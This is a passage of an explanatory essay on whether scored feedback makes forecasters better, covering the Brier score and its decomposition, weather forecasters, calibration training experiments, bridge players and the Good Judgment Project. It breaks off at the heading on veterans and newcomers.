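# Does scored feedback on past predictions make forecasters better over time?

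## What scored feedback is and how improvement is measured

A probability forecast states the chance that an event will happen, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow or a 15% chance that a government falls before June. Weather services issue them every day. Intelligence analysts, doctors, gamblers and users of prediction websites make them too, though often less explicitly. A question is settled once its outcome is known, and the forecast can then be scored if someone recorded it. Scored feedback means giving forecasters a number that measures how good their forecasts were, calculated by a fixed rule from their settled questions.

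Forecasters who score their past predictions often look better later. Whether the scores made them better is disputed, because the results could also improve if weaker forecasters gave up or the questions became easier.

In *Calibration of Probabilities*, Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) reviewed research on how well stated probabilities match what happens. They found that weather forecasters with several years' practice did well, while most other people did badly, usually because they were overconfident. For forecasts of quantities such as tomorrow's high temperature, the reviewers could not say whether the weather forecasters did well because of training, experience, special instructions, or the kind of thing they were forecasting. Tournaments, in which many people forecast the same questions and compete for the best score, also leave the source of skill unclear. *The Psychology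 of Intelligence Analysis*, a study of 743 people who forecast 199 world events over two years, reports that skill was "surprisingly consistent over time". We would expect this if scores mainly show who was already good, but rankings can also stay the same while everyone improves.

### The Brier score

The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, which comes from Glenn Brier's work at the U.S. Weather Bureau. For yes-or-no questions, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all questions. Lower scores are better: a perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. The original version, in Brier's *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), adds up the squared differences for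 every possible outcome (for example, both rain and no rain), so it runs from 0 to 2 and is exactly double the simpler version on yes-or-no questions.

Brier worried that older scoring schemes gave forecasters a reason to state something other than what they believed, and his rule removes that reason. A forecaster who believes the chance of an event is p but states f should expect a score of p(1 − p) + (f − p)², where lower is better. The stated forecast doesn't affect the first term, and the second is zero only when f equals p. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% should therefore expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, 0.25 by saying 90%, and 0.30 by saying 100%.

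A score means little without a baseline to compare it with. Brier gave the example of ten rain forecasts that scored 0.19 on his 0-to-2 scale. It had rained on three of the ten occasions, so someone who couldn't tell the occasions apart and forecast a 30% chance each time would have scored 0.42. The 0.19 suggests skill because it is better than that baseline.

### What the score is made of

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to divide the score into three parts:

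Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

Calibration error and discrimination are calculated by grouping forecasts by the probability stated. Calibration error is the squared gap between that probability and how often the events in the group happened, averaged over all the forecasts. Discrimination, which many papers call resolution, is the squared gap between how often the events in each group happened and how often events happened overall, averaged in the same way. Uncertainty is the overall frequency multiplied by one minus itself. It depends only on the questions and is largest when half the events happen.

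A forecaster can have almost perfect calibration and no discrimination. *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000) repeats the example of a doctor who always puts the chance that a newborn will be a boy at 50%.

Suppose a forecaster has 100 settled questions and gave 50 of the events a 90% chance and the other 50 a 30% chance. Half of the 100 events happened.

| Stated probability | Questions | Events that happened | Frequency | Squared gap from stated probability | Squared gap from overall 50% |
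|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 30% | 50 | 10 | 20% | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The calibration error is 0.01, discrimination is 0.09 and uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The Brier score is 0.01 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.17.

This forecaster states probabilities ten points too high in both groups. If feedback corrected this entirely, so that 90% became 80% and 30% became 20%, the score would fall only from 0.17 to 0.16. Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows that, in general, calibration error is the difference between the forecaster's score and the score after such a correction (0.17 − 0.16), and discrimination is the difference between the corrected score and the score from always stating the overall frequency (0.25 − 0.16). To get well below 0.16, the forecaster has to get better at separating events that will happen from those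 that won't. If 45 of the 50 events in the upper group happened and only 5 of the 50 in the lower, and the forecaster said 90% and 10%, the score would be 0.09.

Most of the possible gain in this example would therefore come from improving discrimination, which is also harder than improving calibration. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert point out that statistical adjustment can always correct calibration afterwards but cannot improve discrimination. Correcting this forecaster's calibration in a spreadsheet could give the same improvement as perfect calibration feedback.

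Novices may have much more to gain from better calibration. In Stone and Opel's experiment, students who knew little about art history judged which of two periods a work came from. On the harder slides, their initial scores were about 0.29, worse than if they had said 50% every time. Their calibration error was about 0.095 and their discrimination only about 0.05. Calibration feedback therefore has more room to help people who start out badly calibrated, and a result from beginners may not transfer to people who have forecast for years.

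The three-part split also has limits that matter for tournaments. Murphy designed it for repeated forecasts of one kind of event, such as rain. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, examined a contest sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, with questions on everything from elections to disease counts. There the overall frequency of "yes" has no clear meaning, because it depends on how the organisers phrased each question. Suppose the 50 questions in the lower group of the example above were reversed, so that "will the treaty collapse?" became "will the treaty survive?". The forecaster would then give those questions 70%, and 40 of the 50 events would happen. The Brier score would still be 0.17 and the calibration error still 0.01, but events would now happen 80% of the time in both groups, so measured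 discrimination would drop from 0.09 to zero. Merkle and Hartman propose averaging over the possible ways of labelling the answers.

Small numbers of questions also distort the split. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 80% to each of ten events has only about a 30% chance of seeing exactly eight happen. Chance alone produces an average calibration error of 0.016 in a group of this size, which is larger than the real calibration error in the example.

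### Outcome, performance and environmental feedback

Forecasters might learn from several kinds of feedback. Suppose a commuter guesses each morning how likely the bus is to be late. Outcome feedback is what happened on one question, such as the bus arriving ten minutes late. Performance feedback describes the accuracy of the forecasts as a whole, such as a monthly tally showing that the bus was late on only 60% of the mornings when the commuter had said 90%. Environmental feedback is information about the thing being forecast, such as a neighbour's remark that the bus is always late during school term.

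Stone and Opel, who took the distinction from earlier work by the decision researchers Benson and Önkal, illustrate environmental feedback with the example of telling a doctor that high fever goes with pneumonia. A month's tally can prompt the commuter to say 60% instead of 90%, but it contains nothing about school terms, so it doesn't help in telling late mornings from punctual ones. Scored feedback is performance feedback based on settled questions and a numerical rule such as Brier's. Experiments that compare the kinds of feedback can help show whether scored feedback improves discrimination as well as calibration.

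In practice the kinds of feedback overlap. Forecasters who see enough outcomes can keep their own tally, and a bad score may prompt them to read up on the subject. Both would count as effects of feedback, but only the reading adds knowledge of the subject.

### Why scores improve without any learning from them

The simplest alternative explanation for a better score is that the questions got easier. Suppose only one event in ten happens, as with questions about whether a stable government will fall this month. A person who says 10% every time scores 0.09, far better than the 0.17 of the forecaster in the example, without being able to tell which events are more likely.

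Difficulty also affects calibration. People tend to be overconfident on questions they get right 50–70% of the time and underconfident on those they get right 80–100% of the time, which psychologists call the hard–easy effect. Stone and Opel describe an experiment in which Lichtenstein and Fischhoff trained people to tell European from American handwriting. The trained group was better calibrated than an untrained group, but it also answered more questions correctly (71% against 51%), and the experimenters attributed its better calibration to the task being easier for it.

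When forecasters choose their own questions, comparisons between people also become doubtful, because those who favour one type of question may differ from those who avoid it. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) addresses this by comparing each person's calibration on one type of question with their calibration on another.

Scores may also improve because forecasters have better information than before. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) tested AI forecasting agents, some of which kept nothing from their earlier research and so had no experience of their own to build on. These agents' Brier scores still improved by about a tenth between the early and late stages of an event, as new evidence came in, while the scores of models without research tools hardly changed. The gains were largest in the intervals when the most new evidence appeared. Similarly, a human forecaster's scores may improve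 as a deadline nears, or after the office buys a better computer model, even if the forecaster has learned nothing from experience.

A group's average score can improve because weaker forecasters leave. If one forecaster scores 0.15 and another 0.25, their average is 0.20. If the second gives up, the average improves to 0.15, even though neither forecaster has got better. Scored feedback makes this more likely if poor scores discourage people. Inviting only the best performers back has the same effect.

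Luck also complicates measuring improvement. *Mean and Regressive* (Farrell, 2010) retells a story about the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who lectured Israeli Air Force flight instructors in the 1960s on the advantages of praise over punishment. One veteran objected that cadets he praised for a clean manoeuvre usually did worse on the next attempt, while those he shouted at usually did better. He had noticed a real pattern but drew the wrong conclusion from it. An unusually good or bad manoeuvre is partly luck, so the next one tends to be more ordinary whatever the instructor says. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

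If forecasters' scores in one season correlate 0.5 with their scores in the next, and the spread of scores stays the same, people who scored 0.10 worse than average in the first season will, on average, score only 0.05 worse in the second because of regression to the mean. If they received a report on their poor results between seasons, the report would seem to have halved their deficit even if it had no effect. The best forecasters' scores would tend to get worse, which would partly hide any real learning.

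Practice may help even without scored feedback. Stone and Opel's control group got no feedback and spent the 45-minute training period on an unrelated task. Its accuracy on the easier slides still rose from 75% to 79%, and its discrimination improved by a statistically significant margin.

The last rival explanation for improvement is instruction, which may be the hardest to rule out in published work because training programmes usually deliver scores together with advice. Even in Stone and Opel's experiment, students who got performance feedback spent a few minutes with an experimenter, looked at a chart of their results and heard suggestions, chiefly to avoid extreme probabilities. The gain could have come from the chart or from the advice. On a larger scale, in *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues attribute their Good Judgment Project's victory in the intelligence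 agency's contest to training, to teamwork and prediction markets, to putting the top performers together in elite teams, and to better ways of combining forecasts. Those four things could have made the project's forecasts better than the crowd's even if individual forecasters learned nothing from their scores.

### A test that would isolate feedback

A clean test would randomly assign forecasters from one pool to three groups that answer the same questions in the same period. One group would learn neither outcomes nor scores, another would learn only the outcomes, and the third would get both. Comparing the last two groups would separate the effect of scores from the effect of learning the answers. Nobody would receive advice. After some rounds, the experimenter would give everyone new questions of comparable difficulty and report calibration and discrimination separately. The analysis would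 have to account for dropouts, since they can leave the groups no longer comparable.

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) shows why a comparison group is needed. In this experiment, 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells showed signs of cancer. Between the first and last phases, they practised with an AI model in three randomly assigned groups, each of which saw the model's predictions displayed differently. All three groups became more accurate, by roughly three to four percentage points, so any of the displays would have looked successful if its group had been studied alone. Comparing the groups showed that only one display improved calibration.

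Studies without random assignment can only approximate a comparison between equivalent groups. *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* (Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, 2023) reports modest gains from less than half an hour of training among 153 business students, who each made 52 forecasts about college football. The study estimated the gains by matching, or comparing students with similar recorded characteristics, but those records can miss traits such as keenness.

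The experiment in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration* (Martin and Mandel, 2025) comes close to the ideal. In two rounds, with 610 and 871 participants, people picked the more populous of two urban areas and stated their confidence. The researchers compared a control group, a group that learned whether each answer was right, and a group that also got a score for each answer and a summary of their over- or underconfidence. Neither kind of feedback improved calibration. This is strong evidence against the idea that a score alone is enough, at least over a single short course of general-knowledge questions. It leaves open whether scored feedback helps people who forecast real events for years and care about their records.

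It also helps to test people again after the scores stop, because people may simply try harder when they expect a score, and that extra effort could stop when the scoring does. Niu and Harvey (2022), in *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts*, did this in their experiments and found that the improvement lasted, which they took as a sign of learning.

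Forecasts of world events may take months or years to settle, and estimating even one person's miscalibration often takes 100 or more answers, so a full test of scored feedback can't be done quickly. The available evidence is therefore partial, and people interpret it in three ways. The most hopeful view is that scoring trains forecasters, because regular, exact results show them errors they would otherwise never notice, which they can then correct. Sceptics reply that scores identify people who were already good, and that selection and luck account for most of the apparent improvement. Others doubt that forecasters learn much from scores outside a few favourable fields such as weather, because outcomes elsewhere come too late, too rarely and with too much chance involved.

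## The case that keeping score trains forecasters

Supporters of scored feedback argue that most forecasters don't know how reliable their own confidence is. A doctor or analyst who feels 90% sure can't tell from that feeling whether such predictions come true 90% of the time or 70%. Forecasters can find out by keeping a record of their predictions and the outcomes, and if the figure is 70%, they can say 70% when they feel 90% sure. Supporters expect this to work only for events that, like rain, have prompt and indisputable outcomes and keep recurring, so that a correction based on last month's forecasts still fits next month's.

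### Rain forecasts and the next day's answer

The Travelers Weather Service began issuing rain probabilities in Hartford, Connecticut, in 1955. The national weather service's offices in Los Angeles and San Francisco were doing the same by 1957, and a nationwide programme followed in 1965. These probabilities give the chance that at least 0.01 inch of rain will fall at a particular point, usually the official rain gauge, during a stated period. A forecaster who works on Monday can check on Tuesday whether that much rain fell, and then has to make another forecast of the same kind.

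In *Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World* (1973), Murphy and Winkler thought that meteorology was the only field whose practitioners routinely gave the public probability forecasts. In *Probability forecasting in meteorology* (1984), they still called it unique, because no other field had checked very large sets of probability forecasts in detail against what happened.

The best-known result from those records is Murphy and Winkler's 1977 analysis of rain forecasts by weather service forecasters in Chicago. Over thousands of forecasts, the frequency of rain stayed close to the stated probability. The forecasters also did well when they gave ranges for the next day's temperature with a stated chance of being right, a task most people do very badly. In a 1981 update of their research review, Lichtenstein and colleagues reported that other people's ranges missed the true value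 20 to 50% of the time when they should have missed it 2% of the time.

How much a forecaster can learn from a daily record depends on its length. Suppose a forecaster makes 240 rain forecasts a year and says 30% on 40 of them. If 30% is right, it should rain on about 12 of those 40 occasions, give or take three. If the real frequency is 45%, it will rain on about 18, enough to raise suspicion after one year. If the real frequency is 35%, it will rain on about 14, which could easily be chance. The forecaster would need about 360 forecasts of 30%, or nine years' worth, for a five-point error to stand out from chance as clearly as the fifteen-point error did after one year. Pooling neighbouring probabilities, or the records of a whole office, reduces the time needed. Still, this is consistent with the research, in which the well-calibrated weather forecasters had several years' practice.

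Long practice doesn't remove every bias. Joslyn (2007), a psychologist who studied how forecasters use information about uncertainty, cites ample research in which experienced forecasters gave reliable probabilities, but also evidence that they forecast dangerous weather too often. Missing a storm does far more harm than a false alarm, and the Brier score doesn't account for that difference. Forecasters who lean towards warning people may still have learned how often storms arrive.

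The Chicago forecasters were well calibrated and had plenty of feedback, but their record doesn't show that the feedback caused the good calibration. It also can't separate the effect of scores from the effect of seeing outcomes, because forecasters see the weather whether or not their office calculates scores.

### Two years at Zierikzee

An experiment in the Dutch town of Zierikzee gives more direct evidence because it followed forecasters over time. In *Impacts of feedback and experience on the quality of subjective probability forecasts*, Murphy and Daan (1984) compared probability forecasts from the experiment's first and second years and found that feedback on calibration had helped. Murphy and other colleagues reported a similar benefit from a second field study of weather forecasters in 1985.

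These were working forecasters predicting real weather, so the result doesn't depend on whether laboratory quizzes resemble professional work. The design also addresses some rival explanations, because a forecaster's education hardly changes from one year to the next, and the computer models usually don't change much either.

But Murphy and Daan compared one year with another, rather than forecasters who got feedback with forecasters who didn't. By the second year, everyone had also had a year's practice at putting numbers on their uncertainty, which was a new task for many forecasters outside the United States. Murphy and Daan's title includes both "feedback" and "experience", and comparing two years of a single programme can't separate their effects. The weather could also have differed between the years. A year with fewer borderline days would improve the Brier score by itself, though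 it would be less likely to correct a habit of overstating the chance of rain.

### Two hundred judgements, then a report

Laboratory training can test the effect of feedback separately from weather models, meteorology degrees and years on the job. The classic attempt is Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's *Training for calibration* (1980), which reports two experiments with 24 people in all. In each session, a trainee answered 200 two-choice general-knowledge questions and stated the probability, from 50% to 100%, that each answer was correct. The trainee then received detailed individual feedback on how well those probabilities matched the results.

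In the first experiment, each trainee made 2,200 judgements over 11 sessions. They learned a great deal, nearly all of it straight after the first round of feedback. The second experiment had only three training sessions and produced the same pattern.

The trainees were told only about their calibration and never learned the correct answer to any question, so they couldn't have improved by picking up facts about the subject matter or remembering which answers they had gotten wrong. Their improvement came in experiments that tested performance feedback almost by itself.

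One round of feedback could be enough because 200 answers are plenty for finding a large error. Suppose a trainee says 90% on 50 of the questions and gets only 75% of them right. If the 90% were accurate, chance would typically move the result by about four points, so a 15-point gap is hard to attribute to chance. After seeing that gap, the trainee can start saying 75% in the next session. Further sessions could then correct only smaller errors, which 200 answers can't reliably reveal.

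The trainees improved in a single step, which suggests that they learned a simple rule, such as taking ten points off every high number. A rule like that helps on tasks where people are ten points too confident and does harm where they aren't. The transfer tests fit this reading. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found that trainees' calibration improved modestly on several related probability tasks but not on two others. In an earlier experiment by Adams and Adams (1961), people trained on a series of tasks improved on an untrained one, but by less than on the tasks they had practised.

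About a third of Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainees used probabilities quite well on some tasks before training, so they had little to fix. An average gain across such a group obscures how much more some people needed the feedback than others.

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's result conflicts with the experiments by Martin and Mandel, in which neither learning the answers nor getting a score and a summary improved calibration. The number of sessions can't explain the disagreement, since Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainees made most of their improvement after just one session. The content of the feedback might explain it, because each trainee got a comprehensive report on 200 judgements made in one sitting. There were also few trainees, and since they were willing to answer questions for hours, they may have been unusually keen to improve. A supporter of scoring can reasonably conclude that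 how forecasters receive their scores matters a great deal, but that is a weaker claim than that scores work.

Companies now sell calibration courses that follow the same plan. *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments*, a participant's account, describes one of these courses, a webinar, as a shortened version of the 1980 exercise.

Feedback can also improve forecasts given as ranges. In the experiment in *The effects of feedback on judgmental interval predictions*, people looked at time series and gave ranges that should contain the next value with a stated probability. Their ranges were too narrow at first. After feedback, they made forecasts for new series, which varied in noise and in whether they had a trend, and their calibration improved significantly. Hedging alone did not explain the gain. The researchers had set out to show that feedback works under favourable conditions,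 after earlier attempts to cure overconfidence with it had failed.

### Trained people against experts

In a follow-up study, *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) examined whether people who knew the common errors in probability judgement could avoid making them. They gave 500 two-choice questions like those in the training to 15 people from the training experiments, 12 untrained people recruited through a state employment office, and eight experts. The experts were Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, two of their research assistants, and four other psychologists who had done research on probability judgement. All eight knew the literature on overconfidence.

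The questions were about which of two places had more people (Las Vegas or Miami, for instance), which of two cities was farther from a third, and which of two historical events happened first. Some of the trainees had finished three training sessions three to six months earlier. Others had finished 11 sessions a year earlier. They had seen these questions during that training, mixed in with 2,500 others, but had not been told the answers.

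| | Untrained (12) | Trained (15) | Experts (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers correct | 68% | 68% | 75% |
| Average stated probability | 74% | 65% | 68% |
| Over- or underconfidence | 6 points over | 3 points under | 7 points under |
| Calibration error | 0.0118 | 0.0055 | 0.0100 |
| Answers given 100% | 22.4% | 9.6% | 7.7% |
| Correct when given 100% | 85% | 96% | 97% |

The trained group's calibration error was about half that of either other group, a statistically significant difference. Even a perfectly calibrated person would show an error of around 0.002 on 500 questions of this kind by chance, so the trained group had less than 0.004 left to correct, on average. The difference between groups is clearest in the answers that people called certain. The average untrained person claimed certainty about 112 times and was wrong about 17 of those times, while the average trained person claimed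 it 48 times and was wrong about twice.

The experts, the most interesting group for the argument about scores, had read that people are overconfident, and every one of them was underconfident. Nobody had measured their calibration before they took up the subject, so Lichtenstein and Fischhoff compared them with old data on 19 psychologists, secretaries and research assistants at the Oregon Research Institute, who were much like the experts but knew nothing about calibration. That group had been severely overconfident. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff concluded that the experts had tried so hard to avoid overconfidence that they overcorrected.

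So general advice told the experts which way to adjust their confidence but not how far, which a personal score can show. This may be the best argument for giving people their own scores rather than a lecture on overconfidence, and Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainees, who had received theirs, ended up better calibrated. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff were more hopeful about learning from other people's errors. They thought readers who now knew about both the bias and the overcorrection should be able to give well-calibrated answers, and offered to analyse the results of the first 40 who wrote in to try.

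There are reasons to discount the trained group's lead. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff didn't assign people to the three groups at random, and only 16 of the 24 original trainees agreed to come back. They asked the trained people and the experts, but not the untrained people, to be as well calibrated as possible. They also dropped two people, one trained and one untrained, who seemed to have picked the nearer city instead of the farther one.

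They also had a deeper worry, that the test happened to suit the trained group. They had measured each question's difficulty in advance by dividing the larger population, distance or number of elapsed years by the smaller, so a city twenty times the size of another made an easy question. They split the 500 questions into an easy and a hard half. People got 81.4% of the easy ones right and 57.8% of the hard ones, and nearly everyone's confidence was lower relative to their accuracy on the easy half than on the hard half. From this they estimated that the untrained people would be neither over- nor underconfident on a test where they got about 78% right, the trained people on one where they got 63% right, and the experts on one where they got 58% right. The trained people had got 67% right in the last round of their training and got 68% right on this test, so they might have been better calibrated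 simply because the new questions were about as hard as the old ones.

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff then measured how much each group's confidence changed with difficulty. They divided the drop in average stated probability from the easy to the hard questions by the drop in the share of correct answers. A ratio of 1 means confidence fell as much as accuracy did, and 0 means it didn't change. The untrained group averaged 0.37, the trained group 0.30 and the experts 0.60. The share of correct answers was about 24 points lower on the hard questions, so a ratio of 0.30 means trained people lowered their confidence by only about seven points.

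Training therefore seems to have lowered the trainees' confidence on all questions without teaching them to recognize the difficult ones. This helps people who face a steady stream of similar questions, as weather forecasters do. It would help much less with questions that vary in difficulty, and the result leaves open whether feedback can ever improve discrimination.

### Bridge players

Bridge players offer a natural test because they get the kind of feedback that weather forecasters get, but outside a weather office. Each pair of partners bids for the right to try to win a certain number of tricks, or rounds of play. The winning bid, called the contract, amounts to a forecast that the pair can win that many. Within minutes of the bidding, everyone at the table knows whether they did, and the next hand begins.

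The psychologist Gideon Keren (1987) asked bridge players to state the probability that the contract would succeed. Experts were almost perfectly calibrated, and amateurs did less well. Amateurs also see the result of every hand, so outcomes alone can't account for the difference. The experts have played far more hands, and serious players study the odds of how the unseen cards might lie, so they also practise thinking in probabilities.

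The comparison has the same weakness as the weather records. People who misjudge their contracts lose, and many of them presumably stop entering tournaments, so Keren's experts may include people who were good at judging their chances from the start. His study does show good calibration outside weather forecasting, in another activity with rapid, clear and frequent outcomes, among people with no meteorological training and no computer model to consult.

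### Why a coherent forecaster should expect to be calibrated

Probability theory gives a further reason to think that knowing outcomes matters. In *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) reviewed theorems about when a coherent forecaster should expect to be calibrated. A coherent forecaster's probabilities obey the rules of probability, and the forecaster updates them by those rules as evidence comes in. Such a forecaster should always expect to be calibrated if they know how all the earlier events turned out before making each new forecast.

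Let *p* be the probability the forecaster states for the next event after seeing every earlier outcome, and let *X* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. According to the forecaster's own beliefs, the expected value of *X* − *p* is zero, whatever has happened so far, because otherwise *p* would not be their real probability. This also applies to all the 70% forecasts as a group. Each forecast joins the group before its outcome is known, so the selection can't favour events that happen, and the expected gap between the frequency of events in the group and 70% is zero. The typical size of the gap after *n* such forecasts is the square root of 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ *n*, which is 4.6 points after 100 forecasts and 1.4 points after 1,000. This holds even if rain on Tuesday depends on rain on Monday, because the forecaster has already taken Monday into account.

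Forecasters should expect events they give a 70% chance to happen about 70% of the time, but a forecaster with a bad theory of the weather will wrongly expect this too. Keeping a tally is valuable because it exposes the bad theory. If only 50 of 100 such events happen, the gap is more than four times the size that chance would typically produce if the forecasts were right. The forecaster's own beliefs made that result almost impossible, so they have to either change those beliefs or reject the record.

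The guarantee doesn't hold when forecasters don't learn the outcomes. Kadane and Lichtenstein consider events that the forecaster regards as exchangeable, meaning that their order makes no difference and none stands out from the rest. A coherent forecaster who gets no feedback should expect to be calibrated on these events only if they also regard the events as independent, which is often unjustified.

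An analyst has to judge 100 statements from a new informant. The analyst thinks the informant is equally likely to be good, with 90% of statements true, or poor, with 50% true, so the right probability for any one statement is 70%. If the analyst never finds out which statements are true, they should say 70% every time. They can then be nearly certain of being badly calibrated, because the number of true statements will be near either 90 or 50, but they don't know which.

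With feedback, the same analyst adjusts quickly. If the first statement turns out to be true, the chance that the informant is good rises from 50% to 64%, and the probability that the next statement is true rises to 76%. After five true statements in a row, the probability for the next one reaches 88%. If the first statement is false, the probability that the second is true drops to 57%. The analyst needs no calibration training to make these adjustments, only to see each result before making the next judgement.

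Kadane and Lichtenstein concluded from theorems like these that efforts to train people to be calibrated "may be misplaced". They thought studies of calibration could help psychologists build theories of confidence but had less to offer people who assess probabilities in practice. Lichtenstein had published her own training experiments only two years earlier.

The informant example helps explain how such training could go wrong. Suppose the informant is unreliable, and a trainer tells the analyst at the end that the 70% forecasts came true only half the time. The analyst learns to say 50%, which is correct for this informant but wrong for the next one if that one is reliable. The poor score came from something the 100 statements had in common, and it didn't show a fault in how the analyst turns confidence into numbers. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's training failed to carry over to two of the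 other tasks, and that failure looks much like this.

Kadane and Lichtenstein nonetheless suspected that the many findings of overconfidence were valid, even though no earlier researcher had tested whether people regarded the questions as independent. The figures on certainty support them. A coherent person who says 100% leaves no room for error, whether or not the questions are related, yet the untrained group in the follow-up study was wrong on 15% of the answers it called certain. Training that stops people from claiming certainty they don't have corrects a real mistake, and the trained group made far fewer of these claims.

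### Computer guidance, education and selection

Weather forecasters differ from most people in more than the feedback they get. They have studied meteorology, employers have selected them for the job, and they see computer forecasts before making their own.

Computer guidance is the most serious of these problems. By the time *Probability forecasting in meteorology* came out, the weather service was also using statistical procedures to produce probability forecasts for many variables, which meteorologists call objective forecasts. A forecaster who copied a well-calibrated computer forecast every day would be well calibrated without learning anything. Murphy and Winkler had already studied this issue by 1973, when they reported on three experiments in four weather service offices. One of the experiments examined how guidance forecasts affected the rain probabilities that forecasters gave.

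Newer evidence suggests that people still add something to computer models' forecasts, though less than they used to. Forecasters at the US Weather Prediction Center, a national office that forecasts rain and temperature, beat the models' raw output over many years. But a comparison published in 2014 found that they did not beat the best guidance available at about the same time, which combined many model runs and corrected them statistically for past errors. In a university class that forecast the weather in Seattle, students' rain forecasts did not improve with practice, probably because the models were already so good. Knowledge of the area still helped with short-range forecasts of cloud, wind and temperature.

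Meteorologists build the corrected guidance by comparing old forecasts with what happened and removing the errors, so it is a product of keeping score. Scored outcomes can clearly make forecasts better, but here the improvement comes from a statistical procedure, and the forecaster may only be reading the result.

Education is easier to rule out as the cause of the improvement in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's experiments. The trainees had no accompanying course, and they improved after a report on their own answers, too quickly for education to explain. Students in large introductory meteorology courses at Iowa State University also became more skilful forecasters over time, but they were being taught, so we can't tell from their improvement how much practice contributed.

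Selection can explain why people who have kept a job for ten years have good records, but not why the same trainees gave better probabilities in their second session than in their first, as long as both averages include the same people. It does weaken the follow-up study, because a third of the original trainees didn't return. Those trainees may have been the ones who found the exercise dull or discouraging, and they may also have learned the least.

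## The case that scores pick out good forecasters without improving them

Sceptics of scored feedback usually agree that organisations should keep score. They see a forecaster's record as a measurement, like a runner's time, which shows who is fast without making anyone faster. An agency that scores a hundred analysts for a year can assign the hardest questions to the ten best, weight their forecasts more heavily, and stop asking the worst. Its forecasts would improve the next year even if no analyst had learned anything from the scores.

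On this view, forecasters differ mostly in things that a score can't change quickly, such as intelligence, knowledge of the world and willingness to spend hours on the news. So people who have received scores for several years should forecast no better than equally able newcomers. A long tournament that takes in new recruits every year can test that prediction by comparing experienced and new forecasters on the same questions, which neither the quiz training nor the Dutch weather experiment did.

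### The Good Judgment Project

The Good Judgment Project, a research team based mainly at the University of Pennsylvania, competed against four other university teams in a tournament run by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research agency of the US intelligence community. The tournament had four seasons of about nine months each between September 2011 and May 2015. The project did so much better than the other four teams that IARPA stopped funding them after the second season.

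Each season had 100 to 150 questions about world politics and economics, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. To keep the questions hard, IARPA tried to avoid events with less than a 10% or more than a 90% chance of happening. Questions stayed open for a little over three months on average. Forecasters chose which ones to answer and could change their forecasts at any time.

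Each forecast stood until the forecaster changed it, and the project scored it for every day it stood. Suppose a question was open for 100 days, and a forecaster said 25% for the first 60 days and 10% for the last 40. If the event didn't happen, the forecaster scored 0.125 on each of the first 60 days and 0.02 on each of the last 40, using the original 0-to-2 version of the Brier score, for an average of 0.083 on the question.

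Once ten questions had closed, the project calculated everyone's average score and updated it each time another question closed. Forecasters could see their own scores, and leaderboards showed the user names of the best. Participants earned gift certificates worth $150 to $250 a season for answering enough questions, but nothing extra for accuracy. The project did most of what supporters of scored feedback recommend, including using an exact scoring rule, clear outcomes and regular reports. Its main shortcoming was that forecasters might wait months to learn the answer to a question.

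The project also ran experiments inside the tournament. In the first season, it randomly assigned 2,246 people to twelve groups, which differed in training and in whether people worked alone or with others (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*). People who returned in later seasons usually stayed in the same kind of group. All the groups received feedback on their accuracy, so the experiments can measure the effects of training and teamwork but not of scores.

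### What an hour of instruction added

In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) analysed the training experiment over all four seasons. The training, which took less than an hour, taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, change their forecasts in proportion to new evidence, average independent estimates, use statistical models carefully, and watch for common biases. It also explained the difference between calibration and discrimination.

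The analysis covers people working alone who attempted more than 30 questions in a season. Because forecasters picked their own questions, Chang and colleagues compared each score with the average for that question. A score of zero is therefore average, and lower is better.

| Season | Trained forecasters | Untrained forecasters | Trained average | Untrained average | Reported gain from training |
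|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 119 | 152 | −0.05 | +0.07 | 10% |
| 2 | 205 | 194 | −0.10 | +0.05 | 12% |
| 3 | 97 | 116 | −0.08 | 0.00 | 6% |
| 4 | 131 | 102 | −0.01 | −0.08 | 7% |

The season 4 averages are given as printed in the article's text, which would mean the untrained group did better. But the same sentence reports a significant 7% gain from training, so the two averages are probably swapped. The article's abstract also gives the range of gains as 6 to 11%, though the gain in the second season was 12%.

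These gains are modest but impressive for an hour's training, and they were statistically significant in every season. They show that people can learn to forecast better. But the untrained forecasters saw their scores for about nine months each season, and the trained group was still ahead at the end. If scores alone could teach people to look up how often similar events happen, the untrained group should have caught up.

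The training itself contained a little feedback. People answered test questions, said how confident they were, and then learned how accurate they had been. Chang and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of this exercise from the effect of the advice.

In the fourth season, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which of the principles they had used in explaining a forecast. Forecasts that relied on comparisons with similar past events were more accurate than others. Forecasts whose explanations mentioned a post-mortem, a review of what went wrong with an earlier forecast, were less accurate. But Chang and colleagues point out that people usually hold post-mortems after bad forecasts, so we can't tell from this result whether the reviews helped.

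### Veterans and newcomers

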